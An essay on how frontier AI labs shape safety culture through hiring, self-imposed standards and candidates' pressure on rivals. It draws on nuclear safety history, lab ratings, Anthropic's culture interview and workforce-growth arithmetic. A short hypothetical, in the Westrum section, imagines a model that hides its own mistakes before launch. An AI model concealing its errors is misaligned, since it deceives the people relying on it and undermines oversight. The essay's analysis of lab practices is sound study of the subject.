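# Hiring, Internal Standards and Informal Alliances as Ways to Shape Safety Culture at Frontier AI Labs

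## What safety culture is and why AI labs try to shape it

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats danger when safety conflicts with speed or profit. The term comes from nuclear power and is now also used for airlines, hospitals, railways and, more recently, frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These companies make most of the safety decisions about their models themselves. Apart from seeking legislation, people who want to improve those decisions can try to influence whom a lab hires, what rules it sets for itself and what it expects of its rivals. All of these depend on culture to some degree, because a rule has little effect if nobody respects it, and careful recruits soon stop giving warnings if they learn that doing so annoys their boss.

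### Origin in the Chernobyl inquiry

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986, in its report on that April's reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. INSAG is an expert panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

Rule-breaking only partly explains the Chernobyl disaster. *Chernobyl*, a retrospective by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, reports that nobody had ever stated a number of vital operating policies, so the operators did not violate them when they put the reactor into a dangerously unstable state. Nor had anyone clearly told the operating organisation how hazardous this type of reactor was at low power.

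INSAG gave a full definition five years later, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). It described safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in both organisations and individuals, that make safety "an overriding priority" and ensure each safety issue gets the attention it deserves. This meant that a plant's policy should put safety above output and project schedules when they conflict. Management sets policies, provides resources and assigns clear responsibilities, and staff have to respond with alertness and a questioning attitude. INSAG wrote that good practices are essential but "not sufficient if applied mechanically".

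Attitudes are intangible and therefore hard to measure, so the group also proposed to judge them by their tangible signs. It expected everyone in the industry to reply, "But this is what we do already", so it described those signs in detail and added questions for self-examination, which it did not intend as a yes/no checklist. Decades later there is still no agreed definition of safety culture. *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail safety body RSSB, lists several competing definitions, the plainest of which is "the way we do things around here".

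### Rules, stated values and what people do

Edgar Schein, a management scholar at MIT, offered a way to look beyond the reply that INSAG expected. He divided culture into three levels. Artifacts are what a visitor can observe, including behaviour, practices and written rules. Espoused values are what the organisation professes in vision statements and speeches. Basic assumptions lie beneath both, and members rarely put them into words because they take them for granted. *Nuclear Safety Culture*, from nuclearsafety.info, quotes Schein's advice that investigators find where conduct and professed values conflict, then work out what is driving the conduct.

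xAI, the lab that Elon Musk founded in 2023, provides a case where rule, stated value and conduct come apart. The company professes to consider safety and security seriously as it develops its models. In its safety framework (a lab's published document linking levels of model capability to required tests and safeguards) it committed itself to sharing evaluation results. Then in July 2025 it released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report such results. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, record the episode. They add that xAI's draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded them on cyber evaluations, and that the final version, published in August, left them out.

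Someone who had read only the value statement, or only the rule, would have wrongly predicted what xAI would do with a finished model. The one missing document may have been an oversight and does not prove much about what xAI's staff assume. Following Schein, an investigator would next ask who decided to ship and what they thought would happen if they waited, but outsiders rarely get the chance.

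The American sociologist Ron Westrum classified organisations by how they handle information, especially bad news. Suppose an engineer finds, a week before launch, that a model sometimes conceals its own mistakes. Labs with identical reporting policies could respond differently. In what Westrum called a pathological culture, managers hoard information for their own power struggles and punish the engineer for raising the problem. In a bureaucratic culture, the engineer files a report through the proper channel, where it may sit until after the launch because the problem belongs to another department. In a generative culture, people pass the finding to whoever can use it, thank the engineer and look into how the fault arose.

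### The labs and what outsiders cannot see

Besides xAI, the American companies usually counted as frontier labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; and Meta, which owns Facebook. Google's AI arm, Google DeepMind, has its roots in London. China has DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, and France has Mistral.

Worry about other people's safety culture recurs in the history of these companies. Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, partly because they feared what Google might do with advanced AI. At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. His sister Daniela Amodei, also from OpenAI, became its president. The founders have presented the split as a disagreement over safety and over whether they could trust OpenAI's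 direction. That is their own account, and it suits a company that markets itself as more careful than its rivals. Still, it is fairly clear they were betting that a new organisation, staffed from the start by people who shared their worries, would make different decisions from OpenAI, though founding it also gave OpenAI another competitor.

Trying to shape safety culture makes sense because outsiders can't see much of what a lab does. A lab decides what to train a model on, which dangers to test for, how thoroughly to test for them and when its own staff may start using the model, often before anyone outside the lab has used it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can cause harm even if the company never offers it to the public. The paper also says that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, and that when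 a developer gives assessors more access, it can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

Of the nine companies covered in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing of its models related to use inside the company. It said outside testers finished only after a period of broad internal use. During that period, the main safeguard was the judgement of OpenAI's own staff.

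Governments have left most of this to the companies. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord under which each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Its commitments, which include internal controls and outside assessment, are voluntary, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

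### How far culture can prevent accidents

Sociologists have argued since the 1980s about how much a good culture can do to prevent disasters. Karlene Roberts and her colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley studied organisations, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that had far fewer disasters than their work would suggest. They attributed this largely to culture, an explanation known as high-reliability theory. Crews trained constantly, checked one another's work, treated small errors as warnings and, in an emergency, let the person who knew most take charge, regardless of rank. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor could call off a landing.

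Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, had taken a gloomier view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. He argued that some systems have parts that interact in ways nobody can foresee and processes that run too fast for anyone to interrupt. In such systems, small faults will eventually combine into a large one, however conscientious the staff are, and every added safety device creates new interactions. On this view, safety culture may make accidents rarer but cannot rule them out.

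So which kind of organisation is an AI lab? Carrier crews repeat the same operation thousands of times on equipment they know well, and a navy loses no customers when it waves off a plane. A lab builds a new model every few months and finds out what the model can do partly by using it, which is much closer to Perrow's case. On the other hand, a release is not a runaway reactor. A lab can nearly always wait another month, and what makes waiting hard is usually a rival's launch. That sort of hurry is commercial, and people can resist it in a way that they cannot resist reactor physics. (Models that act at machine speed on a lab's own computers are another matter, and there Perrow's worry applies in full.)

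The history of disasters suggests that culture can do more to prevent accidents than Perrow thought. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reviewed catastrophes such as Chernobyl, the Bhopal gas leak and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They concluded that people had known about the hazards well beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures had kept organisations from acting. Some of the teams working on the shuttle knew that its rubber seals could fail. Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who investigated the case, wrote that a "normalization of deviance" at NASA obscured and undermined such concerns. A generative culture should catch this kind of failure. Hindsight makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is, though, because people investigate the warnings that came before disasters but not the ones that came to nothing.

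Kroll and colleagues treat safety as an emergent property that arises from the interaction of people, incentives, organisations and machines, so a system can fail even when every component works to specification. The hazards they list include permanent rush, a habit of "no bad news" and compliance for show. They argue that safety takes continual effort, management and repair. If they are right, a lab cannot create a safety culture just by adding an interview question or a policy, because the effect of either depends on everything around it, including what the company rewards. Their lessons concern AI systems in use today, and they reject the framing of AI as a source of existential risk, a worry that motivated many of these labs' founders.

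### How outsiders rate the labs

Stelling and colleagues, working at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework earned 0% on a criterion it never mentioned and 100% for exemplary treatment. One researcher first scored governance, which includes culture, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. They considered only the text of each framework and gave "we may" less credit than "we will". Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%.

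Three of the criteria concern culture. The first is tone from the top, or whether leaders clearly commit to managing risk. Anthropic, xAI, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 each scored 50% on it, while Google DeepMind and Meta scored 10%. The second is risk culture in daily work. Nvidia led with 75% for building risk awareness into engineers' routines and running safety drills. Anthropic and xAI scored 50%, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. The third is speaking up, on which Anthropic and G42 scored 90% and xAI and Microsoft 75%. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but didn't promise not to retaliate. Nearly all the other companies scored 10% or less.

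Anthropic got its 50% for risk culture by committing to regular information-security training, and xAI got the same score for saying that it might survey employees about where AI is heading. Both are weak evidence about the companies' cultures. By these measures, xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, sets a better tone than Google DeepMind. Two smaller problems are that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the paper discloses, and that the paper scores a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

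The Future of Life Institute assesses more than the frameworks. For its July 2026 index, it gathered company documents, news reports and survey answers, and a panel of seven experts graded the companies from A to F. The table shows some of the results beside the framework scores.

| Lab | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Quality of whistleblowing policy, out of 10 (index) | Governance and accountability (index) | Overall grade (index) |
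|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 5.7 | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 5.4 | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 5.6 | C- | C |
| Meta | 21% | 4.7 | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 1.0 | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), seven months earlier, gave xAI a D overall. xAI did not return the survey this time, so some of the drop in its grade may be due to the missing response rather than to its conduct.

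The whistleblowing policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are similar in quality on paper, but the companies' governance grades range from B to D+. Some of that difference comes from how the companies have behaved. Reviewers marked Meta down partly for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director. The grades also reflect company structure, so they don't measure culture alone.

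Of the index's 37 indicators, the one on reporting culture comes closest to measuring safety culture. The institute's idea of good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. None of the nine company entries cites such a survey. According to Anthropic's entry, the company publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and endorsed SB 53, a California law that protects whistleblowers. The entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Alibaba Cloud consist mostly of legal disputes, leaks, dismissals and resignations. The institute found no reported incidents at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and its reviewers disagreed about how to interpret that. A lack of reports could mean that staff feel safe or that they are too frightened to talk.

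The institute admits that it may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on practices it can document, and that it cannot verify what companies report. It also campaigns on AI risk, and companies score better on one of its indicators if they endorse a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

A lab's published documents can make its safety culture look worse or better than it is. A lab with sound habits may publish little, perhaps because detailed promises create legal risk, while a lab with poor habits may promise a lot to improve its reputation. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits, and that public scoring may encourage promises made for show. A lab's choices when safety conflicts with other goals, such as meeting a launch date or keeping a contract, are better evidence, but outsiders learn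 of few such choices.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine safety culture directly, through governance records and staff interviews. They place the best current practice at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, and at the lower levels auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since said they will host embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Such an evaluator might at least see how the company treats an engineer who reports a problem a week before launch.

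## Selecting staff who will put safety first

How a company treats an engineer who brings bad news depends partly on who else works there. In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the American organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that an organisation's structure and habits come almost entirely from the people in it. He described a cycle in which people apply to organisations that seem to suit them (attraction), the organisation picks the applicants who seem to fit (selection), and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave (attrition). As this cycle repeats, the staff grow more alike. Schneider traced their shared character back to the founder, whose goals influenced who joined first.

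Attraction–selection–attrition theory suggests that a lab whose founders worry about AI is likely to keep making cautious choices, even where no rule applies, if it keeps recruiting mission-motivated people, meaning those who would accept a real loss of pay or success for the sake of safety. But the same process applies to whatever attracts people to the lab, so a lab that makes its staff rich will attract people who want to be rich.

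Automation may also make each hiring decision more important. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's AI agents were working about six hours for every hour its employees worked, and that its hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise. The managers presumably mean judgement about work rather than morals. Still, when agents do most of the implementation, an employee's main contribution is to decide what to ask for and whether to trust the result, so what that employee cares about matters more.

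### Who applies

A lab starts to shape its pool of applicants before it reads any CVs. Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, lists seven company principles, the last of which is "Put the mission first", and calls the mission the "final arbiter" in the company's decisions. The company also offers to match employees' donations of their shares one for one, up to a quarter of each person's grant. That benefit is valuable only to people who plan to give money away, so it should attract them more than others.

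Anthropic reports that about half of its technical staff had no prior experience in machine learning. Recruiting this widely makes it easier to select for motives, because the company is not limited to people who already know how to build large models.

Other labs advertise different attractions. In *Build AI that advances humanity*, xAI promises "fast execution" and a strong sense of urgency. OpenAI's published values in 2025, as listed in the University of Miami's *get a job at openai interview process and top questions* (2025), began with a commitment to safe and beneficial AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). They also included "intense and scrappy" and the advice "When in doubt, scale up". Someone who thinks the field is already moving too fast might well apply elsewhere after reading that.

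Money attracts people to all these companies, including Anthropic. Salaries there reach $850,000, not counting shares, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*. Interviewers have to work out why each person applied, because the careers page can't filter applicants by motive.

### Anthropic's culture interview

A culture interview is a job interview that tests a candidate's values and motives rather than technical skill. Anthropic has held culture interviews "since day one", its president said in Bain Capital Ventures' *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup's Culture in Hypergrowth* (2024). She advised founders to write down their values early, with examples of how each would change what someone does, and to assess candidates against them as objectively as possible. Otherwise, she warned, interviewers go by "vibes" and hire people who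 resemble themselves.

Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question*, published in August 2026, gives the fullest account of the interview. Every candidate goes through it with an employee nominated for the task. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the decision sent its stock to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety trade-offs that could reduce revenue. A former employee said the questions differ because interviewers get suggested questions but not a full script. Candidates also have to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. According to The Decoder, a candidate may face up to five rounds of interviews and tests, and failing this one all but ends the application.

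The question about the stock seems to have been added to the interview later. Two former employees told Axios that it was not previously part of the process, and posts on Blind, a site where people discuss their employers anonymously, suggest that candidates were being asked it in 2025. Anthropic may have added it because the shares had become valuable enough to tempt people.

It is not clear what the question measures. Candidates can claim to be at peace with losing everything without giving anything up. One person wrote on Blind that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy, and would want to do good while also building a business that lasts. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Yet the answer is close to Anthropic's public position, since the company's careers page claims that "the market agrees" with its emphasis on safety. As candidates remember it, the question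 also asks how they would feel, which is a poor guide to what they would do, because someone can be miserable about losing a fortune and still vote to stop.

The question about a moral quandary is probably the better one, because it concerns something that happened. An interviewer can ask who else was involved, what the candidate stood to lose and what they did the next day. These follow-up questions may expose a made-up story, though perhaps not a rehearsed one.

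Many candidates do rehearse for these interviews. A Bloomberg reporter has described a "cottage industry" of firms and career coaches that prepare them. Some applicants spend an average of $4,600 on this preparation, and The Decoder reports that current OpenAI and Anthropic employees do some of the coaching anonymously. Aline Lerner, founder of the preparation company Interviewing.io, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars makes sense if it adds $200,000 to your salary.

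Coaches can teach candidates to show doubt as well as enthusiasm. IGotAnOffer, a coaching firm, advises clients not to echo Anthropic's own statements and to show "a healthy degree of skepticism". Anthropic bars AI help in live interviews unless it says otherwise, but its *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* encourages applicants to prepare by asking Claude what the company values in candidates. Such preparation isn't dishonest, but it means that a reasonably diligent applicant arrives knowing what the interviewer hopes to hear.

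### How the other labs screen

OpenAI's *Interview guide* lists "alignment with our mission and values" among the qualities the company looks for, but no separate interview to test it. Candidates have introductory calls, in which they should expect to discuss their motives, then a skills assessment, then four to six hours of final interviews focused on their own field. *How to Stand Out to OpenAI Recruiters* (OpenAI, 2025) advises applicants to prepare a thoughtful answer to "Why OpenAI?" and to show ownership, agency and curiosity, including about the ethical implications of their work. OpenAI's summary of one of its recruiting events, *Careers at the Frontier Part Two*, says the company recruits for curiosity, humility and concern for safety. That is the company's description of itself, and the published process does not show how an interviewer would reject a brilliant engineer who lacked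 concern for safety.

Google DeepMind describes its interviews as largely competency-based and promises to assess everyone on clearly defined criteria. It considers values mainly in referrals, where an employee who recommends a friend has to vouch for the friend's work and alignment with the company's mission and values. *Applying for technical roles*, an older, undated article by three DeepMind staff (Behbahani, Parkyn and Rosca), describes a culture interview at the end of the process for research scientists, in which recruiters discussed DeepMind's mission with the candidate. The company's current guide for applicants does not list a culture interview by name, though the "final interviews" may include something similar.

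xAI selects for ability. Technical staff rather than recruiters assess the applications, each of which must include a statement of exceptional work, and the interviews that follow are mostly technical. The opening call with an engineer lasts 15 to 30 minutes and "doesn't go deep on values or culture fit", according to the University of Miami's *get a job at xai interview process and top questions* (2026). After that call, one applicant for a platform job ended up with a referral to the safety team, because their experience suited it better. This is only one case, but it suggests that xAI fills safety posts the way it fills any other. Elon Musk used a similar test in 2026 for the AI team at SpaceX, his rocket company. In Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Is Now Reading All SpaceX Job Applications Himself*, he asks applicants to email three bullet points that prove "exceptional ability".

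Reports about Meta's recruiting tend to concern what it pays rather than how it screens, so a comparison would be guesswork.

Most of these descriptions come from companies' own pages for applicants, and interviewers at any lab may ask about safety even if no stage of the process is devoted to it. Still, Anthropic is the only one of the five labs with well-documented evidence of a current interview that a strong engineer can fail for having the wrong values.

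### How the pool and coaching change the result

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much such an interview can do. Suppose 1,000 people reach the culture interview and 40% are mission-motivated. The interview passes 90% of the mission-motivated candidates and 40% of the rest, and everyone who passes joins. The table compares this case with two others. In the first, the prospect of getting rich has changed who applies, and only 15% of candidates are mission-motivated. In the second, the share is still 15%, but coaching has also raised the pass rate of candidates who aren't mission-motivated to 70%.

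| Case | Mission-motivated candidates who pass | Others who pass | Mission-motivated share of hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the pool mission-motivated | 360 of 400 | 240 of 600 | 60% |
| 15% of the pool mission-motivated | 135 of 150 | 340 of 850 | 28% |
| 15% of the pool, and others coached | 135 of 150 | 595 of 850 | 18% |

The interview is equally accurate in both cases, but the mission-motivated share of hires falls by more than half in the second. This is because passing the interview multiplies the odds that a candidate is mission-motivated by a fixed ratio of the two pass rates, here 90 to 40, or 2.25. Odds of 40 to 60 become 60 to 40, but odds of 15 to 85 become only about 28 to 72. To get back to 60% with the second pool, the interviewers would have to reject roughly nine in ten of the candidates who are not mission-motivated, while still passing 90% of those who are.

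Coaching does less damage than the change in the pool. If coaching began while 40% of candidates were still mission-motivated, their share among hires would fall from 60% to 46%. But a company could easily misread the effects of coaching. More people pass in the third case than in the second (730 compared with 475), so a manager looking at those totals might conclude that candidates' values were improving.

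The example leaves out another filter, which is the offer itself. Anthropic does not negotiate pay, so a candidate with a higher offer from another lab has to decide whether to accept less. If 90% of the mission-motivated candidates who pass the interview accept, and only half of the others do, the mission-motivated share in the first case rises from 60% to 73%. Amodei reportedly applied the same principle to existing staff when Meta approached several of them with offers worth tens of millions of dollars. He told employees that he did not want a bidding war that rewarded a few people, according to Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles*. But a fixed offer filters candidates only if it is worse than the alternative. If candidates expect the equity that comes with it to rise sharply in value, someone who cares only about money will accept it as readily as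 anyone else.

### How well interviews predict conduct

Nobody seems to have measured whether pass rates of 90% and 40% are realistic for a culture interview at a lab, but psychologists have a century of data on hiring in general. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett et al., 2022) re-examined the evidence on common hiring methods. It found the strongest correlation with later job performance for structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. That correlation was 0.42, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For unstructured interviews, the correlation was 0.19.

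In the first case of the worked example, the correlation between being mission-motivated and passing is 0.5, so the example somewhat overstates how well the interview works. In the third case, with coaching, the correlation drops to about 0.16. The comparison with Sackett and colleagues' results is rough, because they measured job performance, mostly from supervisors' ratings, which don't show whether someone would give up a fortune. Their results do support Daniela Amodei's advice to define the qualities in advance and assess everyone for them in the same way. An interviewer working from suggested questions follows that advice only partly.

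Faking is common too. *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview* (Julia Levashina and Michael Campion, 2007) found that more than 90% of the undergraduate job candidates surveyed had faked in some way. That includes mild polishing, but 28% to 75% admitted to conduct closer to lying, depending on the type. These students had far less at stake than an applicant to Anthropic.

If the interview does find people who fit, the company should gain loyal and contented staff. *Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work* (Amy Kristof-Brown and colleagues, 2005) pooled studies of person–organisation fit, the match between an employee and the organisation, often in terms of values. Fit correlated at 0.44 with job satisfaction and 0.51 with commitment to the organisation, but at only 0.07 with overall job performance. People who fitted were also slightly less likely to leave (−0.14). Loyalty could help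 or harm safety, because a loyal employee may stay and fight for a delay, or may trust the leadership too much to ask for one.

The evidence on accidents supports selection less strongly. *Workplace Safety* (Christian et al., 2009) compared personal characteristics with features of the workplace as predictors of accidents and injuries. The strongest predictor was the work group's safety climate, meaning its members' shared view of how much safety counts there, with a correlation of about −0.39. Personality traits had weaker links. The data mostly covered physical injuries in ordinary workplaces, and a correlation cannot show how much a good climate prevents accidents and how much accidents worsen the climate. But a lab that took the finding seriously would worry at least as much about what happens to recruits in their first year as about what they said at the interview. Selection also affects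 the climate, because new recruits will be part of it when the next year's group arrives.

### Recruits as a source of pressure on rivals

Anthropic's leaders hope that hiring will change other companies as well as their own. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, Dario Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that "almost without fail", other companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. He was already making the request in 2024, when he told a conference that he asked recruits to write up their reasons in a document for the company they had turned down (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*). After this has happened five times, he said, the company "gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same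 thing.

The mechanism is plausible because few people can do this work. A lab that loses several of them over a practice it lacks starts to see the lack as a hiring cost, and copying the practice may be cheaper than outbidding Anthropic for the next candidate. Amodei sees this as part of a "Race to the Top," in which market-like forces spread good practices, and he thinks it works to some extent even for a company that is not in the lead.

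Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates who want a job at Anthropic, and know that it requires cultural fit, will cite the practice just to get hired, whether or not they care about it. The rival would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good anyway. But a rival that realizes this is happening may stop listening to candidates, including the sincere ones.

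Another weakness is that rivals only need to respond if they want the same people. By Schneider's theory, a lab that advertises speed and selects for exceptional ability will attract applicants who like speed, and it may lose very few of them to Anthropic over safety. The same mechanism could also work against caution. If researchers started turning Anthropic down because its safety checks slowed their work, Anthropic would be under pressure to relax those checks.

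Amodei names neither the rivals nor the practices they copied, so the account is hard to check. One such practice may be publishing a safety framework, which Anthropic first did in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within about eight months. Recruits may have contributed to this, but the British government had also asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023, and companies copy one another for many reasons.

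Better evidence would include a practice that recruits had named and internal messages showing that managers at the rival company adopted it because they had lost candidates. Researchers could also compare practices that recruits often mention with equally sensible ones that they never mention. If rivals adopt both at the same rate, the recruits' messages probably have little effect. A survey of people who had held offers from several labs, run by someone other than their new employer, would show how many really chose on grounds of safety. Whether the rival kept the practice after it began to delay launches would also matter, because a company can set up a team to please candidates and then ignore it.

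### Whether screening breeds conformity

Schneider himself warned that as staff grow more alike, an organisation may become less able to notice that the world has changed, or to respond if it does. At an AI lab, people who share a picture of how AI will go wrong may prepare carefully for that danger and overlook another. They may also come to treat their company's success as part of the mission, and then almost any compromise that keeps it ahead can look like a contribution to safety. On its careers page, Anthropic credits its mission with letting staff act quickly together instead of being pulled in several directions, but this is an advantage only if the direction is right.

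Defenders of screening reply that people can share a priority without sharing opinions. The crews in Karlene Roberts's studies of aircraft carriers all put safety first, and this allowed a junior sailor to stop a landing. The Decoder reports that Anthropic expects candidates to think critically about the company itself, and Bain Capital Ventures says the interview is meant to allow disagreement. On this view, rejecting people who don't care about safety would not reduce the range of ideas about how to achieve it.

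This reply has some merit, but criticising your employer in an interview is easy when you know that the interviewer wants some criticism. It is harder to object to a launch when colleagues you like all support it. The question about the stock tests only willingness to lose money, which is a different trait from willingness to annoy friends. An interviewer could test for the second trait by asking when the candidate last opposed a decision that everyone around them supported, and what they lost by doing so. Labs could also hire some people who doubt the founders' theories but share their caution. It is not clear from the accounts of Anthropic's interview whether the company does either.

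### Whether safety-minded people should join a lab

Some people who worry about AI think that people who care about safety should not join frontier labs at all. They point out that most jobs at a frontier lab help it build stronger models or sell more of them, whatever the employee's motives. A talented person who joins to improve safety may therefore mainly shorten the time everyone has to prepare. A lab known for caution could even do more harm this way than a reckless one, because it can recruit people who would never work for a reckless lab.

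This argument has some historical support. Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, then helped lead OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which preceded ChatGPT. Safety research can have the same effect. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, partly to make AI do what people want, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Amodei concedes a tension in his strategy, since a company can do more to raise its rivals' standards when it leads, but "being ahead also accelerates the field".

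Labs pay so much because good candidates are scarce, and the person they choose is probably better at the work than the next on the list. This weakens the common reply that somebody else would take the job anyway. The reply holds up best where many people could do the job about as well but few would do it carefully, because a safety-minded recruit then adds some caution without speeding up the work much.

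A more ambitious reply is that a careful lab at the frontier can test the strongest models, show that a safeguard is practical and press rivals to adopt it, which nobody outside can do. Mowshowitz thinks the value of this depends on how good the safeguards are. If the industry's best practice is still far from adequate, as he believes, racing towards stronger AI to spread it is not worthwhile, especially since a company could spread it from second place.

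Anthropic is the most selective lab, but in October 2026 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the campaign group Encode AI, concluded that it was mainly trying to win the race to superintelligence and that safety came second. He listed nine of its actions over the previous year that he thought had undermined its commitments. Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies why* also reports Amodei's reply that a list of the things Anthropic did for safety at a commercial cost would far outweigh Calvin's, some of whose items he disputed. Such costs are hard to verify. Anthropic lost government contracts when it refused to give the US military unfettered use of its technology, but its Claude app then went to the top of the American download charts, and Axios points out that the refusal may not have cost it revenue on balance.

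For someone deciding whether to accept an offer, the job itself probably matters more than the company's overall record. An engineer who makes training faster helps the lab move faster every working day, but can promote caution only on the rare days when a decision is close and someone asks for their view. The case for joining is much stronger for someone who will test models for dangerous abilities, secure them against theft or have a say in whether to release them. Even in those jobs, a recruit's influence depends on whether managers listen, so a candidate could reasonably ask in the culture interview when the team last delayed a launch and who asked for the delay.

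## What rapid growth and wealth do to a selected workforce

A lab that hires quickly from a less committed pool can lose the character its founders selected for, even if no employee changes their mind. Money makes this more likely, because the success that pays for the hiring also attracts people who would not have applied when the company was small and its shares were worth little.

### How growth dilutes a culture

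Suppose a company starts the year with 1,000 people, grows by 150% and loses 10% of its original staff. It ends the year with 2,500 people. Only 900 of them were there at the start, so it must have hired 1,600. In general, if g is the year's growth and a the year's departures, both as shares of the starting staff, newcomers make up this share of the staff at the end of the year:

(g + a) / (1 + g)

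In the example that is 1.6 / 2.5, or 64%.

Now let m be the mission-motivated share of the old staff and h the mission-motivated share of the hires. The new share for the whole company is:

[m(1 − a) + h(g + a)] / (1 + g)

If m is 80% and h is 28%, the share that the culture interview produced in the earlier example after the prospect of wealth changed who applied, then 720 of the 900 veterans and 448 of the 1,600 newcomers are mission-motivated. That is 1,168 of 2,500 people, so the mission-motivated share of the company falls from 80% to about 47% in one year.

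After a second year at the same rates, the share falls to 35%. Each year, the gap between the company's share and the share among its hires shrinks to (1 − a)/(1 + g) of its previous size, or 36% in this case. So the company soon resembles its recent hires, whatever the first hundred employees were like. With growth of 20% instead of 150%, the share after one year would still be 67%.

When a lab grows this fast, retention has little effect on the share of staff who are mission-motivated. That share would be 49% instead of 47% if nobody left during the year, and 46% if everyone who left were mission-motivated. The quality and number of new hires matter far more.

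The formula assumes that mission-motivated people leave at the same rate as everyone else, that hires stay until the end of the year and that nobody's motives change. Its least realistic assumption is probably that everyone has equal influence. If veterans hold all the senior posts, a lab may keep making cautious decisions long after its average employee no longer cares much about safety. But the junior staff who run the tests are usually the first to see bad news, and they are increasingly likely to be new.

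### How fast the labs have grown

Growth of 150% a year is close to what Anthropic has experienced. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports from the company's stock market filing that headcount rose more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and 30 September 2026. Over 21 months, that works out at about 150% a year. Anthropic had roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026), and about 5,300 nine months later, a figure that Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes from the same filing. (Press reports in the autumn of 2026 were still giving 2,500 or 3,500.)

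At least 3,000 of those 5,300 people, or 57%, had therefore been at Anthropic for less than nine months. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026), the investor Paul Kedrosky similarly estimates that the median employee has been at the company for roughly nine months.

OpenAI went through this earlier. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, the engineer Calvin French-Owen (2025) recalls that the company had a little over 1,000 people when he joined in May 2024 and over 3,000 a year later. By then, he had been there longer than 70% of his colleagues. The formula gives the same 70% for growth of 200% and departures of 10%. He adds that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly", including reporting structures and hiring.

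Comparable figures for the other labs are hard to find. Google does not publish a separate headcount for Google DeepMind. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that analyses hiring data, left Meta's AI staff out of its study of the labs because LinkedIn does not list them separately from the rest of Meta.

The mix of jobs has changed as the labs have grown. SignalFire finds that the labs' staffing in sales, marketing and design now looks much like that of big technology companies. At Anthropic, technical departments fell from 61% to 56% of staff in a year, according to the-geek.ru's *ИИ меняет рынок труда*, a Russian summary of an internal company report. A salesperson who has promised a customer a model by a certain date has a reason to want it released on time, even though salespeople don't decide whether it is safe to release.

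### Turning newcomers into believers

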